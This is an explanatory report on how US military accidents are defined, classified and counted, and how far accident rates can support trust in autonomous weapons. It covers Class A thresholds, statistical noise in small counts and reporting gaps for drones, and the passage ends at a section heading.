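# Accident and loss rates in military systems, and whether trust in autonomous ones depends on proven safety

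## What counts as an accident, a loss, an autonomous system and trust

Armed forces lose aircraft, ships, vehicles and people to accidents every year, in peacetime as well as in war. In October 2025 a US Air Force pilot on a training flight near Oklahoma City mistakenly shut off the fuel to his engine and wrecked an OA-1K Skyraider II, a small propeller-driven attack plane. No one was hurt, and Air Force Special Operations Command's *AFSOC releases OA-1K Accident Investigation Board report* puts the cost at $17.9 million. In April 2026 a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter jet in flight testing for the Air Force, crashed shortly after takeoff, also without hurting anyone. *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), an announcement by the manufacturer, General Atomics, says the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, causing the crash.

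Accident figures are one place to start when deciding whether to trust a weapon like the YFQ-42A, which does part of its job without a person directing it. Human operators crash too, and armed forces keep count. But they count by rules that an outsider would not guess, and most of the figures are for machines with a person at the controls.

### Accidents, combat losses and friendly fire

US military regulations use "mishap" for what most people would call an accident. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) defines it as an unplanned event, or series of events, that damages property or causes injury or illness. The Air Force Safety Center's *Mishap Investigation Process* gives examples ranging from a full aircraft crash to an ankle sprain at work. To classify an event, an official asks whether it caused death, injury, illness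 or damage, and then whether anyone intended that outcome. Intended outcomes are not mishaps, so the count excludes a missile that blows up on its target and damage that testers expected when they fired one on a range.

A combat loss is equipment destroyed by enemy action. US rules exempt combat losses from accident reporting, including those that occur while manoeuvring in response to hostile fire or a threat the crew merely perceived. A helicopter that hit a ridge while dodging ground fire would therefore not count as an accident. But a loss is not exempt just because it happens in a war zone. When a $23.6 million MQ-9A Reaper, a large remotely piloted drone, crashed in US Central Command's region on 31 August 2025, the Air Force treated the loss as a mishap (Air Combat Command, *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released*, 2026).

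The reason for the separation is that the two numbers measure different things. Accidents reflect design, maintenance, training and weather, most of which the owner can do something about. Combat losses depend heavily on the enemy's defences and on how much danger commanders accept, so a very well-built aircraft can have a terrible combat record. Add the two together and the total will jump when a war starts, even if the machine has not changed at all. (A planner working out how many replacements to buy does need the total. An engineer looking for faults doesn't.)

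Friendly fire, an attack that hits one's own or allied forces by mistake, fits neither description neatly. It happens in action against a real or supposed enemy, but the enemy does not cause the damage. The Department of Defense treats it as a special group within its mishap system and requires both a legal investigation to establish the facts and a safety investigation to prevent a repetition. Counting it separately makes sense because it has different remedies, and better ways of telling friend from foe will do more to prevent it than better engines. Flight hours are also a poor basis for measuring its rate, since the danger comes from engagements.

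The US definition of friendly fire covers friendly troops, officials and contractors, along with aid workers and volunteers operating alongside US forces. It does not cover bystanders, such as a family in a passing car. If a weapon misidentifies that car as an enemy vehicle, a tally of friendly fire will not include the error, even if the same error would have killed a friendly patrol.

### Class A mishaps and the accident rate

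The most serious US category is the Class A mishap, an accident that kills someone, leaves someone with a permanent total disability, destroys an aircraft or does at least $2.5 million of damage. The damage threshold was $2 million until October 2019. In the Naval Safety Command's table, Classes B to E range from permanent partial disability or $600,000 of damage down to minor injuries and $1 of damage.

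The Skyraider crash qualifies as a Class A accident on two grounds, the destroyed aircraft and the cost of the damage, although both people on board survived. A sailor's fatal fall from a ladder also qualifies. A Class A count therefore includes both fatal accidents and costly equipment losses, so it can't be read as a count of deaths.

Under a special rule for drones, destroying one that weighs less than 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) is not by itself a Class A mishap. For larger drones, the 2011 instruction is inconsistent. Its flow chart puts any destroyed aircraft above that weight in Class A, but a glossary entry requires a destroyed drone to meet the cost or injury threshold first. The discrepancy doesn't affect a Reaper, which costs many times the cost threshold, but it could affect a cheaper aircraft of similar size.

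A bare count also punishes whoever flies most. The usual correction is the accident rate, which divides accidents by exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which an accident could have happened. For aircraft the convention is:

accident rate = (number of accidents ÷ flight hours) × 100,000

The US Navy had 12 Class A aviation mishaps in fiscal year 2025, a rate of 1.60 per 100,000 flight hours (Naval Safety Command, 2026). That implies about 750,000 flight hours in total. The Navy therefore had one such mishap for every 62,500 flight hours, or roughly seven years of non-stop flying by a single aircraft.

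Accident rates are conventionally given per flight hour, which suits some aircraft better than others. If most of the danger lies in takeoff and landing, a drone that circles for a whole day will have a lower rate than a trainer that lands every hour, even if its takeoffs and landings are just as dangerous. Ships and ground vehicles need other measures of exposure, such as time at sea or miles driven.

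### How far to trust a small count

By 11 August 2026 the Navy had recorded 13 Class A aviation mishaps for the fiscal year, up from 10 at the same date a year earlier, and the rate had risen by about a third, from 1.55 to 2.09. This increase is weak evidence that flying had become more dangerous.

Serious accidents are rare, and their number varies from year to year even when the underlying danger stays the same. If accidents happen independently and the danger is constant, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation (the typical scatter) equals the square root of the average count. About 95 per cent of results fall within two standard deviations, so a count of n has a margin of roughly twice the square root of n.

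For 13 accidents the margin is about 7, so the count is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from 6 to 20. For 10 accidents the range is about 4 to 16, which mostly overlaps with the first. The margin for the difference between the two counts is twice the square root of their sum, 23, which is nearly 10. The actual difference was 3, well within that margin.

In the longer series, from 2016 to 2025, the Navy's yearly counts of serious accidents were 8, 13, 12, 8, 10, 13, 15, 7, 9 and 12, an average of 10.7. Chance alone would produce a typical scatter of about 3.3 around that average, and the actual scatter was about 2.7. An official in 2023 could have announced that serious accidents had halved in a year, from 15 to 7, but the ten counts are also consistent with no change in the underlying danger. They can't rule out a change either, because a real improvement of a quarter would be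 very hard to see in counts this small.

The relative margin shrinks slowly as the count grows. With 4 accidents the margin is as large as the count itself, with 100 it is 20 per cent, and with 400 it is 10 per cent, so halving the relative margin takes four times as many accidents. The rule is crude for counts below about ten and useless at zero, where it gives no margin at all, even though a short period without a crash does not prove that crashes are impossible.

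The assumption that accidents are independent holds less well for software. Every aircraft running the same version of an autopilot has the same errors, whereas one pilot's slip with a fuel lever does not make a pilot in another squadron more likely to repeat it. One software flaw could therefore bring down several aircraft in similar conditions, and correcting it could remove the danger from the whole fleet. Losses from before a correction are evidence about a version that no longer flies. General Atomics, for example, changed the YFQ-42A's software before test flights resumed.

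### Remotely piloted, automated and autonomous

People use "drone" for almost anything that flies without a crew on board, which hides the distinction that matters most for reading loss figures, between remote control, automation and autonomy. A remotely piloted aircraft has a person flying it from a distance over a radio or satellite link. An automated function carries out fixed instructions, as when an autopilot holds a set height. An autonomous system can choose and carry out actions for part of a task without a person directing each one, for instance by planning its own route around a storm. The border between automated and autonomous is blurred, and one aircraft can combine a remote pilot for the landing, an autopilot for the cruise and some freedom to reroute itself if the link fails.

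Most data on drone losses concern remotely piloted aircraft, so they provide little information about how well a machine makes choices. They can still help in understanding engines, airframes, radio links and crews who fly without feeling the aircraft move.

US policy, set out in the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines autonomous weapons by whether they can choose their own targets. Under the 2023 version, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, provided they need no further input to attack. The 2012 version said "human operator". The 2023 version drops "human" but still defines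 an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out, so the change seems minor. The directive also applies to semi-autonomous weapons and to guided munitions capable of automated target selection.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, when an update of the directive was pending, argues that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse it with narrower terms such as "operator-supervised". A single label is too coarse. The YFQ-42A's maker calls it semi-autonomous, but it was destroyed by a weight and balance error that could also have brought down an unarmed cargo drone. It is more useful to ask which functions a machine performs by itself and who can intervene.

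People can still cause autonomous systems to fail, because someone has to load an aircraft, set its limits and decide where to send it. Human Rights Watch notes that the US directive lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the possible causes of failure.

### Safety, reliability and lawful use

A weapon is safe if it causes no unintended harm, whether to its crew, friendly forces or bystanders, and reliable if it does its task when called on. A torpedo that never leaves its tube may be perfectly safe but is useless. Design choices that improve safety can reduce reliability. For example, a drone that holds fire whenever its sensors disagree will make fewer mistaken attacks but will also let more real targets go.

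Lawful use differs from reliability and safety because it depends on what people do with the weapon. A missile may hit the chosen building every time, and its launcher may never have injured a technician, but neither fact makes it lawful to aim the missile at a working hospital. The US Department of Defense tells those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement. It separately requires the weapons to have demonstrated reliability, among other qualities, under realistic conditions.

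Accident statistics mostly concern the first of these properties, and they measure it best when something expensive breaks. The accident rate does not rise when a drone fails to find its target and flies home undamaged, although the drone has been unreliable, or when a drone precisely destroys an unlawful target.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that shows in people's willingness to rely on something. Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves that reliance. People's trust often doesn't match a system's trustworthiness. An operator may ignore a warning system that is nearly always right, or follow one that is plainly wrong. The aim is calibrated trust, which is reliance that matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand.

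The last few words of that definition matter for people as well as machines. The Skyraider pilot had 2,300 flight hours in the U-28, a reconnaissance plane, including several hundred as an instructor, but only 37 in the Skyraider, according to White (2026), in *An Air Force special operations prop plane crashed after pilot turned off fuel*. His record was a good reason to trust him in a U-28 but a much weaker one in the Skyraider, so he flew with an instructor in the rear seat. The plane still crashed, because although the student quickly corrected the fuel lever, the instructor, who had taken the controls, did not know that and went straight for an emergency landing. Thousands of uneventful hours over a test range are likewise a weaker reason to trust a drone in war, even with a person supervising it.

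Trust in an autonomous system also means different things for different groups. Operators decide from moment to moment whether to follow the machine or override it, and they learn by using it. Commanders decide whether to send it, often based on test reports and other people's advice. Most of the public will never handle the system, and their trust is closer to consent for their government to buy and use such weapons in their name. Other states usually have the least information. An ally wants to know that the drone flying beside its pilots will not shoot at them, and a rival may have to judge whether a drone crossed its border on orders or because of a malfunction. Measuring trust in one of these groups therefore doesn't measure it in the others. A poll of voters, for example, doesn't show whether pilots rely too heavily on an autopilot.

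The two main sources of evidence that a system deserves trust are loss data and safety assurance. Loss data record how machines and their crews have fared so far. Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, together with the process that produces them, and it has to come before the losses happen. Do these give operators, commanders, the public or other states good grounds for trusting an autonomous military system?

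## How accidents are recorded and what the records leave out

The Skyraider crash should add one to the Air Force's count of Class A accidents. A 2011 Department of Defense instruction, which binds every service, sets out nine steps for recording an accident. At several of these steps, an official makes a choice that can change the total.

### From a crash to a number in a table

Officials first confirm that an accident happened, then check it against 21 exemptions, which include enemy action, sabotage and ordinary wear. A training crash clearly falls under none of these, so officials next assign it a category. It is a "flight" accident because the pilot intended to fly and the crash damaged the aircraft. A plane slipping off a jack in a hangar would be a "ground operations" accident, and turbulence that broke a crew member's leg without damaging the plane would be a "flight-related" one.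 The Navy publishes figures for each category and for all three combined, so a reader who mistakes the flight figure for the combined one gets too low a number.

An accident's class depends on injury and cost. Officials record a destroyed aircraft at the price the government originally paid, plus the cost of modifications, without adjusting for inflation. A bomber bought in 1985 is therefore recorded at 1985 prices, whatever a replacement would cost. A damaged aircraft doesn't count as destroyed just because its owner decides not to repair it. In that case, officials record the estimated cost of repair or of destruction, whichever is lower. For a component with no known repair bill and no standard repair price, they record 15 per cent of what it cost new.

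A service has 45 days to tell the Pentagon's safety officials about a Class A accident, but only 48 hours to report friendly fire and eight hours to tell the federal workplace safety agency about a civilian death. New or corrected data should reach a central database within five working days. When an accident involves two services, officials assign it to one of them, and all the deaths and damage count only in that service's statistics.

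### Two investigations of the same crash

Two teams may investigate a crash like the Skyraider's. A safety investigation aims only to prevent future accidents. A legal investigation gathers evidence for lawsuits, compensation claims, discipline and the public. Nobody on the safety team may work on the legal investigation of the same accident. The accident reports that outsiders can read generally come from the legal investigation, as did the Skyraider report that Air Force Special Operations Command released.

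The safety and legal investigations are separate so that witnesses will speak candidly. In accidents involving aviation, friendly fire or complex systems, a safety investigator may promise a witness confidentiality. The investigator must make the promise explicitly and on record, and may not offer it routinely to every witness. The services then may not use the testimony to discipline anyone or to decide who pays for the damage. The promise covers only that conversation, so if a mechanic tells the legal team the same thing, it doesn't protect that second statement.

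Confidentiality also covers the safety team's analysis, including its findings on cause and its recommendations. An animation made only from raw flight-recorder data can usually be released, but one that includes the team's interpretation cannot. A service's safety centre can release a sanitised report, without the date, place, names or serial numbers, but reports on accidents too well known to disguise stay closed. A service may release the findings after 30 years. Under the 2011 instruction, the chairs and senior minority members of Congress's armed services committees may read the parts they ask for during a briefing, but may not pass them on to colleagues.

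Keeping safety investigations confidential is reasonable, because a pilot who expects punishment for skipping a checklist has every reason not to mention it. But confidentiality also makes it harder for outsiders to judge a machine. If a safety team concludes that an autopilot's display misled the crew, the finding goes to the engineers, who can make the most use of it. The public learns of it only if the legal team independently reaches the same conclusion from the wreckage and its own interviews.

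Some accidents involving uncrewed equipment may get no public report. A legal investigation is optional when an on-duty Class A accident damages only government property, unless an aircraft or space vehicle is lost or officials expect a lawsuit, disciplinary action or strong public interest. If an uncrewed boat burned out at sea, the investigation could easily be optional because nobody was on board to get hurt.

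In Britain, the Defence Safety Authority, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence but sits outside the command of the army, navy and air force, convenes a Service Inquiry into the most serious accidents. The inquiry aims to prevent a repetition, not to assign blame, which makes it closer to the American safety investigation than to the legal one. But the ministry normally publishes the report, including causes and recommendations, after removing sensitive passages. Outsiders can't easily tell whether British witnesses say less as a result. Under the US instruction, US investigators may not promise anyone confidentiality in a joint investigation with countries that would not give the American part of the report similar protection.

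### Turning a story into codes

Investigators also code accidents using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) so that analysts can compare them. HFACS sorts human error into acts by the operator, preconditions for those acts (fatigue, poor teamwork, a badly designed switch), supervision, and the wider organisation. It has more than a hundred codes, and many can apply to one accident. "Unintended Operation of Equipment" would fit the Skyraider pilot's slip with the fuel lever, and "Critical Information Not Communicated" would fit the fact that the instructor didn't know the student had corrected it.

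The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety's *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) shows how the services use the scheme. Congress created the Commission after a run of fatal crashes. The Commission's staff read every Class A report from fiscal 2013 to 2018. Acts made up 43 per cent of the codes, preconditions 38 per cent, the organisation 10 per cent and supervision 9 per cent.

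Organisations may play a larger part in accidents than the one-tenth figure suggests. The unsafe act is usually the easiest thing to find, and tracing it back to a staff shortage takes personnel and training records, which the Commission found that investigators don't consistently consult. The coding is also incomplete. An expert at one safety centre told the Commission that about seven in ten Class A reports cite at least one HFACS code, but only three in ten Class C reports do.

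The Commission also cites historical records that attribute 80 per cent of aviation accidents to human factors. Removing the pilot would not necessarily prevent all of these accidents, because the figure includes errors by maintenance crews, who will still be needed, and a machine that replaces the pilot will make mistakes of its own.

HFACS has no obvious category for those mistakes. Its code for an automated system that creates an unsafe situation is listed among the preconditions, with seat problems and poor visibility, as something that leads a person into error. One investigator might file the YFQ-42A's autopilot error under that code and another under the code for poorly designed equipment, so an analyst searching later for failures of machine judgement would have to look under both.

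### A cost line that moves

The cost threshold for a Class A accident was $500,000 until 1989, when the Pentagon raised it to $1 million to keep pace with inflation, so that accidents of similar severity would stay in the same class. The Department of Defense's *Revision to Cost Thresholds for Accident Severity Classification* (2009) raised it to $2 million from the start of fiscal 2010, and it rose to $2.5 million at the start of fiscal 2020. Because prices rise every year but the threshold changes about once a decade or less often, it lags inflation between increases.

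An invented fleet shows what this does. It flies 200,000 hours a year. Every year two aircraft crash and four others hit birds, each needing an engine repair that costs $1.8 million in fiscal 2010. Repair costs then rise by 3 per cent a year:

| Fiscal years | Cost of one engine repair | Class A cost line | Class A accidents a year | Rate per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | $1.80–1.97 million | $2 million | 2 | 1.0 |
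| 2014–2019 | $2.03–2.35 million | $2 million | 6 | 3.0 |
| 2020–2021 | $2.42–2.49 million | $2.5 million | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2022 | $2.57 million | $2.5 million | 6 | 3.0 |

In this example, the accident rate triples, falls by two-thirds and triples again, even though the number of crashes and bird strikes stays the same. Real repair bills vary much more, so the drift in a real fleet would be smaller and more gradual. Still, FLYING magazine named the rising cost of aircraft parts as one reason more Navy incidents were reaching the Class A threshold in fiscal 2021.

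The Pentagon recognised the problem in 2009, when the services were under orders to cut their accident rates by 75 per cent from the fiscal 2002 level by the end of fiscal 2012. Raising the cost thresholds would have achieved part of that cut without preventing any accidents, so the Pentagon's memo required the services to recalculate their 2002 rates using the new thresholds. Any long trend that crosses 1989, 2009 or 2019 needs the same recalculation. Otherwise it is safer to use deaths and destroyed aircraft, which are counted regardless of cost.

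The effect of a change in classification can be hard to determine even with hindsight. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety thinks such a change may partly explain a large spike in Class B accidents in fiscal 2009, but the new cost thresholds applied only from the first day of fiscal 2010.

Cost thresholds also distort comparisons between services. From 2013 to 2018 the Air Force's rate of Class C accidents was more than five times the Army's, which the Commission attributes partly to the higher cost of repairing Air Force aircraft. A dent that costs $70,000 to repair on a fighter is a Class C accident, but the same dent on a cheap helicopter may cost too little to count as one.

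### Small drones and prototypes

US forces sort drones into five groups, mainly by weight. Group 1 goes up to 20 pounds, Group 2 up to 55 and Group 3 up to 1,320. The destruction of a drone weighing less than 1,320 pounds is not automatically a Class A accident. The loss still counts, but its class depends on its cost. A destroyed $2,000 quadcopter falls into Class E, the lowest, which covers losses under $25,000 in Naval Safety Command's table.

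Very little information about the least severe accidents reaches the public. The Commission left Classes D and E out of its analysis because the services had reported them inconsistently. A brigade could crash a thousand quadcopters in separate training accidents without adding to the Class A count.

In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services in a memorandum to treat drones in Groups 1 and 2 as consumables, more like munitions than aircraft. This makes sense for equipment that troops expect to lose, because a soldier who has to answer for every broken quadcopter will avoid using them. The change in accounting does not alter the definition of an accident, which sets no minimum cost.

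In practice, it will probably still mean that fewer losses are recorded, because somebody has to explain missing durable property, while a supply clerk can just reorder a missing consumable. If units also stop logging these drones' flight hours, nobody will be able to calculate an accident rate even for the losses that are reported. Cheap drones are a natural choice for trying out new autonomous software, so accident data could be missing where it would be most useful.

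Prototype crashes can also be left out of the military's figures because of who bears the risk. An aircraft on loan to a contractor for testing is counted only if the government has taken on the risk of losing it. A new production aircraft is the contractor's responsibility until it passes its acceptance flight. An autonomous aircraft's early crashes, which may be the best evidence about its software, can therefore end up in a company's files instead of the military's figures. General Atomics announced the YFQ-42A's crash, but whether it belongs in a Class A total depends on who bore the risk.

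### Totals that change after the year ends

In its table of 4 November 2025, Naval Safety Command (2025) gave the Navy 14 Class A aviation accidents for the fiscal year that had just closed. Six weeks later Naval Safety Command (2025) gave 12, and Naval Safety Command (2026) kept that figure the following August. Other numbers moved too:

| Date of table | Navy 2024, crewed | Navy 2024, uncrewed | Navy 2024, total | Navy 2025, total | Marine Corps 2025, total |
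|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| 16 December 2025 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| 25 August 2026 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 12 | 5 |

Between November and December, one flight accident and one ground accident dropped out of the 2025 total. The tables list no reason, but the most likely one is reclassification, because officials may move an accident to another class as more data comes in. For example, an early damage estimate of $2.6 million can easily become a repair bill of $2.3 million.

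An accident can also be left out of the count. In April 2025 an F/A-18 fighter fell off the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman while the ship was turning to evade a Houthi missile. Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* quotes a Navy spokesperson who explained that the jet was a combat loss because the ship was evading a missile. Another F/A-18, hit by friendly fire during the same deployment, is counted. Leaving out the jet that fell overboard can't explain the revision, because according to Task & Purpose it was not among the 14 to begin with.

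By then, Task & Purpose and PBS's *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025) had reported the early figures, a jump from 8 accidents to 14, or 75 per cent. The 8 matches the November figure for crewed aircraft alone. On the latest counts, the crewed figure rose from 9 to 12, an increase of a third, which chance could easily produce.

The Navy's accident total for 2024 went from 9 to 10 and back to 9 because of two separate changes. The Navy added a crewed accident and later removed the only uncrewed one. The total ended up where it had started, but the record for that year no longer included any serious drone accidents.

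Accident counts can keep changing long after the year ends. Naval Safety Command (2024) listed 25 on-duty Class A accidents on land, at sea and in the air for fiscal 2024, as of November 2024. Naval Safety Command's *Mishap Stats FY25* (2025) listed 22 by the following September, and the count was back up to 24 in December. It is safer to compare years using counts from the same table and to treat the most recent year's count as provisional.

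### Services that count differently

Combining the services' figures adds to these problems, because each safety centre gathers its data in its own way. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal departments for Congress, found that the centres were not collecting standardised data, which left the Pentagon "limited in its ability to compare mishap data across the military services". A Congressional Research Service report had identified the same problem in 2003.

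The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety reviewed more than 6,000 accident reports and found in 2020 that they still left out information. Its staff had to consult up to three documents to get a full account of a single Army accident. Officials at the safety centres warned the Commission not to rely on the reports alone. They were most worried about Class C accidents, for which the unit involved runs the investigation and often leaves fields blank or fills them in wrongly.

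Class C accidents are worth recording properly because there are so many of them. The Commission counted 5,281 in six years, compared with 300 Class A accidents. The general in charge of the Army's Combat Readiness Center told a House subcommittee in 2018 that the difference between the two is a matter of inches or seconds. Near misses must be even more common, but they do not count as accidents, and each service decides how to handle them. If a drone picks the wrong target in an exercise and its supervisor stops it in time, the error does not appear in the accident record.

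Airlines make much more use of such events. The Commission points to a partnership between the US government and the aviation industry that pools safety data to find hazards before they cause crashes. By 2007 the fatal accident rate of US commercial aviation had fallen by 83 per cent, beating the partnership's target of 80 per cent in ten years, though part of the fall came from improvements in aircraft and training that were happening anyway. Pentagon policy already called for similar programmes, such as routine analysis of flight data, but the Commission found that nobody was enforcing it.

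Its main remedy was a Joint Safety Council that would set common standards for data. The council would be made up largely of the services' own safety chiefs and report to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Congress created one in the defence act for fiscal 2022. The Pentagon had set up an earlier body, the Defense Safety Oversight Council, in 2003 to reduce accidents, but it did not meet between fiscal 2010 and July 2018.

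Senators Elizabeth Warren and Dan Sullivan have since secured language in the fiscal 2026 defence act that directs the new council to give Congress executive summaries of three years of safety investigation reports, according to Particle News' *Pentagon data shows 55% rise in deadliest military flight mishaps since 2020*. That goes well beyond letting a few committee leaders read extracts at a briefing, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the summaries. If the services still describe causes differently, congressional staff will have to reconcile the descriptions by hand.

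## Accident rates of crewed aircraft, ships and vehicles

Even with these faults, the records give a rough idea of how often trained people crash expensive machines, and an autonomous replacement ought to do at least as well. In fiscal 2020 US forces had 1.30 Class A aviation accidents per 100,000 flight hours, or one for every 77,000 hours. In the first ten months of fiscal 2024 they had 2.02, or one for every 50,000 hours. Senator Elizabeth Warren obtained these figures from the Pentagon and published them in a letter to the defense secretary, Warren (2025). They cover crewed aircraft only, in flight and on the ground:

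| Service | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 (to 31 July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Navy | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.98 | 0.91 | 1.76 |
| Marine Corps | 1.33 | 0.41 | 3.51 | 2.89 | 3.91 |
| Air Force | 1.72 | 1.14 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.90 |
| All services | 1.30 | 1.08 | 1.64 | 1.48 | 2.02 |

Over the whole period, the Pentagon recorded 4,820 aviation accidents of all classes, 222 of them Class A. They killed 90 people, destroyed 89 aircraft and cost $9.4 billion.

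The overall rate rose by 55 per cent from 2020 to 2024. The rates and the total of 222 together imply at most about 40 Class A accidents in 2020 and 50 in the ten months of 2024. If the danger had stayed the same, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but more likely than this figure suggests, because the comparison ends on the worst of the five years.

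The Marine Corps figure for 2024 also looks wrong, or at least out of date. From 2020 to 2023 the Marines' rates fit the accident counts that Naval Safety Command (2026) publishes, assuming 208,000 to 244,000 flight hours a year. For 2024 the Command lists only three Marine accidents. At the 214,000 hours the Marines flew in fiscal 2025, three accidents would give a rate of 1.4, and the reported rate of 3.91 would require about seven accidents in ten months. Reclassified accidents or incomplete flight hours may explain the difference. The current count shows no sign of the near-tripling since 2020 that PBS reported for the Marines. The naval blogger cdrsalamander also disputes the gloomy reading in *Time for an Aviation Safety Stand Down*, calling fiscal 2024 "a quite safe year". That is fair for the Navy, which had nine accidents, below its ten-year average of 10.7.

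The Army had 15 accidents that year, or 1.9 per 100,000 hours (Defense One, 2025), its worst rate since 2007 (The Intercept, 2025). Apache attack helicopters alone had nine major crashes, a rate of 7.02 per 100,000 hours, which Winkie (2026) calculated from Army data. The Apache rate was still about 6.24 in fiscal 2026, with five crashes by mid-August.

An Apache is several times as likely to have a serious accident per hour of flying as the average US military aircraft. Attack helicopters fly low, often at night, and have little height in which to recover from a mistake, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean that Apache crews are worse pilots. Because rates vary this much between crewed aircraft, there is no single human accident rate for an autonomous aircraft to match. An uncrewed cargo plane with 4 accidents per 100,000 hours would easily beat the Apache's rate but still be a poor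 replacement for a crewed cargo plane.

### How big a jump can chance produce?

Suppose a fleet flies the same number of hours in two consecutive years but has 8 serious accidents in the first and 14 in the second, which were the Navy's initial, unrevised counts for fiscal 2024 and 2025.

If the danger did not change, each of the 22 accidents was equally likely to occur in either year, like heads or tails on a fair coin. The probability of 8 or fewer heads in 22 tosses is 14.3 per cent. A fall from 14 to 8 would have been as surprising as a rise from 8 to 14, so the probability of a gap at least this wide in either direction is twice that, 28.6 per cent (a two-sided p-value of 0.29).

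Researchers conventionally doubt that a difference is due to chance when the p-value is below 0.05. After a year with 8 accidents, the next year would need at least 20 to meet that threshold. But a higher p-value doesn't prove that the risk stayed the same. If the average number of accidents rose by 75 per cent, from 8 a year to 14, a comparison of two single years would fail to detect the increase at least three times in four.

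Pooling accidents across the services helps only somewhat, because the yearly counts are still small. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* reports 54 Class A aviation accidents across the US military in fiscal 2024, the most since 2018, and 39 in 2025, the fewest since 2021. That is a fall of 15, or more than a quarter, but the margin of error for the difference between two such counts is about 19, so the fall could be due to chance.

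### Rising or falling in 2026?

In May 2026 Air & Space Forces Magazine found that the Air Force had had only 11 accidents since October, its lowest rate of the decade. Two months later Gliha and Freeman (2026) reported in *Severe non-combat military aviation ‘mishaps’ up from 2025, data shows* that accidents across all branches had already passed the 2025 total.

Both reports can be right, because the first covered one service up to late May and the second covered all of them up to late July. Several bad accidents also happened between those dates. On 15 June a B-52 bomber crashed shortly after takeoff on a routine test mission, killing the eight people named in Edwards Air Force Base's *Air Force honors B-52 crew during memorial service at Edwards AFB* (2026). The Navy had four more Class A accidents between 24 May and 1 July, one of them fatal, and a Marine F/A-18 crashed in Washington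 state.

The July report is less alarming than it sounds. If the total exceeded by 29 July was 39, the full-year pace was about 48. That is fewer than in 2024, and the increase over 39 could be due to chance.

The Navy had 16 Class A aviation accidents in fiscal 2026, two of them involving uncrewed aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *Navy Class A Aviation Mishaps Reach Decade High*). It last had more in fiscal 2014, with 17. If the underlying average were still 10.7 a year, any given year would have about an 8 per cent chance of reaching 16. The chance of at least one such year in eleven would be better than even, so a total this high would be expected about once a decade by chance.

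The Air Force's year looks much worse when measured by destroyed aircraft. The Air Force Safety Center's *Aviation Class A Mishap Summary* (2026) lists 14 destroyed by 21 May, compared with 5 in all of fiscal 2025. The total had reached 17 by 22 July. The United States had been fighting Iran since 28 February, so it matters whether those 17 include aircraft that Iran shot down.

Most combat losses must be missing from the figure. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), which compiles news reports and official statements, includes at least 45 Reaper drones lost in the war by mid-August. But the 17 probably include aircraft lost in the war without enemy action. Friendly fire destroyed three F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March, and under Pentagon rules that counts as an accident. Ten days later a KC-135 tanker crashed in Iraq after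 an incident involving a second tanker, killing all six crew members, and the Air Force's table shows the same number of aviation deaths for the year to 21 May. A war can thus increase the number of aircraft destroyed by accident while accidents per hour fall, partly because one accident can destroy several aircraft.

### A longer view from India

Trends in the Indian air force's accidents are clearer over decades than from year to year. The Indian parliament's defence committee counted 34 aircraft accidents in the five years to March 2022, and investigators attributed more than half of them to aircrew error. The yearly counts were 8, 11, 3, 3 and 9. A constant level of danger could plausibly have produced all five numbers, so the fall in the third year and the rise in the fifth don't necessarily show that safety changed.

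The Indian Air Force's accident rate fell from 0.93 per 10,000 flight hours in 2000–05 to 0.27 in 2017–22, or from 9.3 to 2.7 per 100,000 hours, the unit used in the United States. The later figure looks close to the US rate, but India does not sort accidents by the Pentagon's dollar thresholds, so the two rates don't show which air force is safer. India cut its rate by about 70 per cent while people were still flying the aircraft, so an autonomous system that takes ten years to develop may have to beat a better human record than today's.

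### Ships

The Navy had 11 Class A accidents afloat in fiscal 2026, compared with a ten-year average of 5.8. The Navy measures exposure in ships instead of hours. It had a little under 300 ships, so the rate was about 3.7 accidents per 100 ships a year.

The evidence for a real increase is stronger here than for aircraft. From 2016 to 2021 the yearly counts were 5, 5, 4, 5, 4 and 2. Since then they have been 8, 8, 10, 7 and 11. The average rose from about 4 to nearly 9 while the fleet stayed about the same size, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. Part of the increase may come from higher repair costs, which push more accidents over the fixed cost threshold, but only very steep inflation could explain all of it.

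The accidents on Naval Safety Command's 2026 list have little in common. Two sailors fell overboard and are presumed dead. Two ships collided, a ship caught fire at sea, and a shipyard accident damaged another ship and injured three people. A fall in Sasebo, Japan, permanently disabled a civilian mariner. Several entries record only an engineering failure or damaged equipment, with nobody hurt. An autonomous navigation system might have prevented the collision, but it would not have prevented the shipyard accident.

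A year with an ordinary number of accidents can also be very deadly. The Navy had only five accidents afloat in fiscal 2017, but two of them, the collisions of the destroyers USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain with merchant ships, together killed 17 sailors. The Navy had 20 on-duty deaths that year, the most in the past decade.

### Vehicles, and deaths in accidents and in combat

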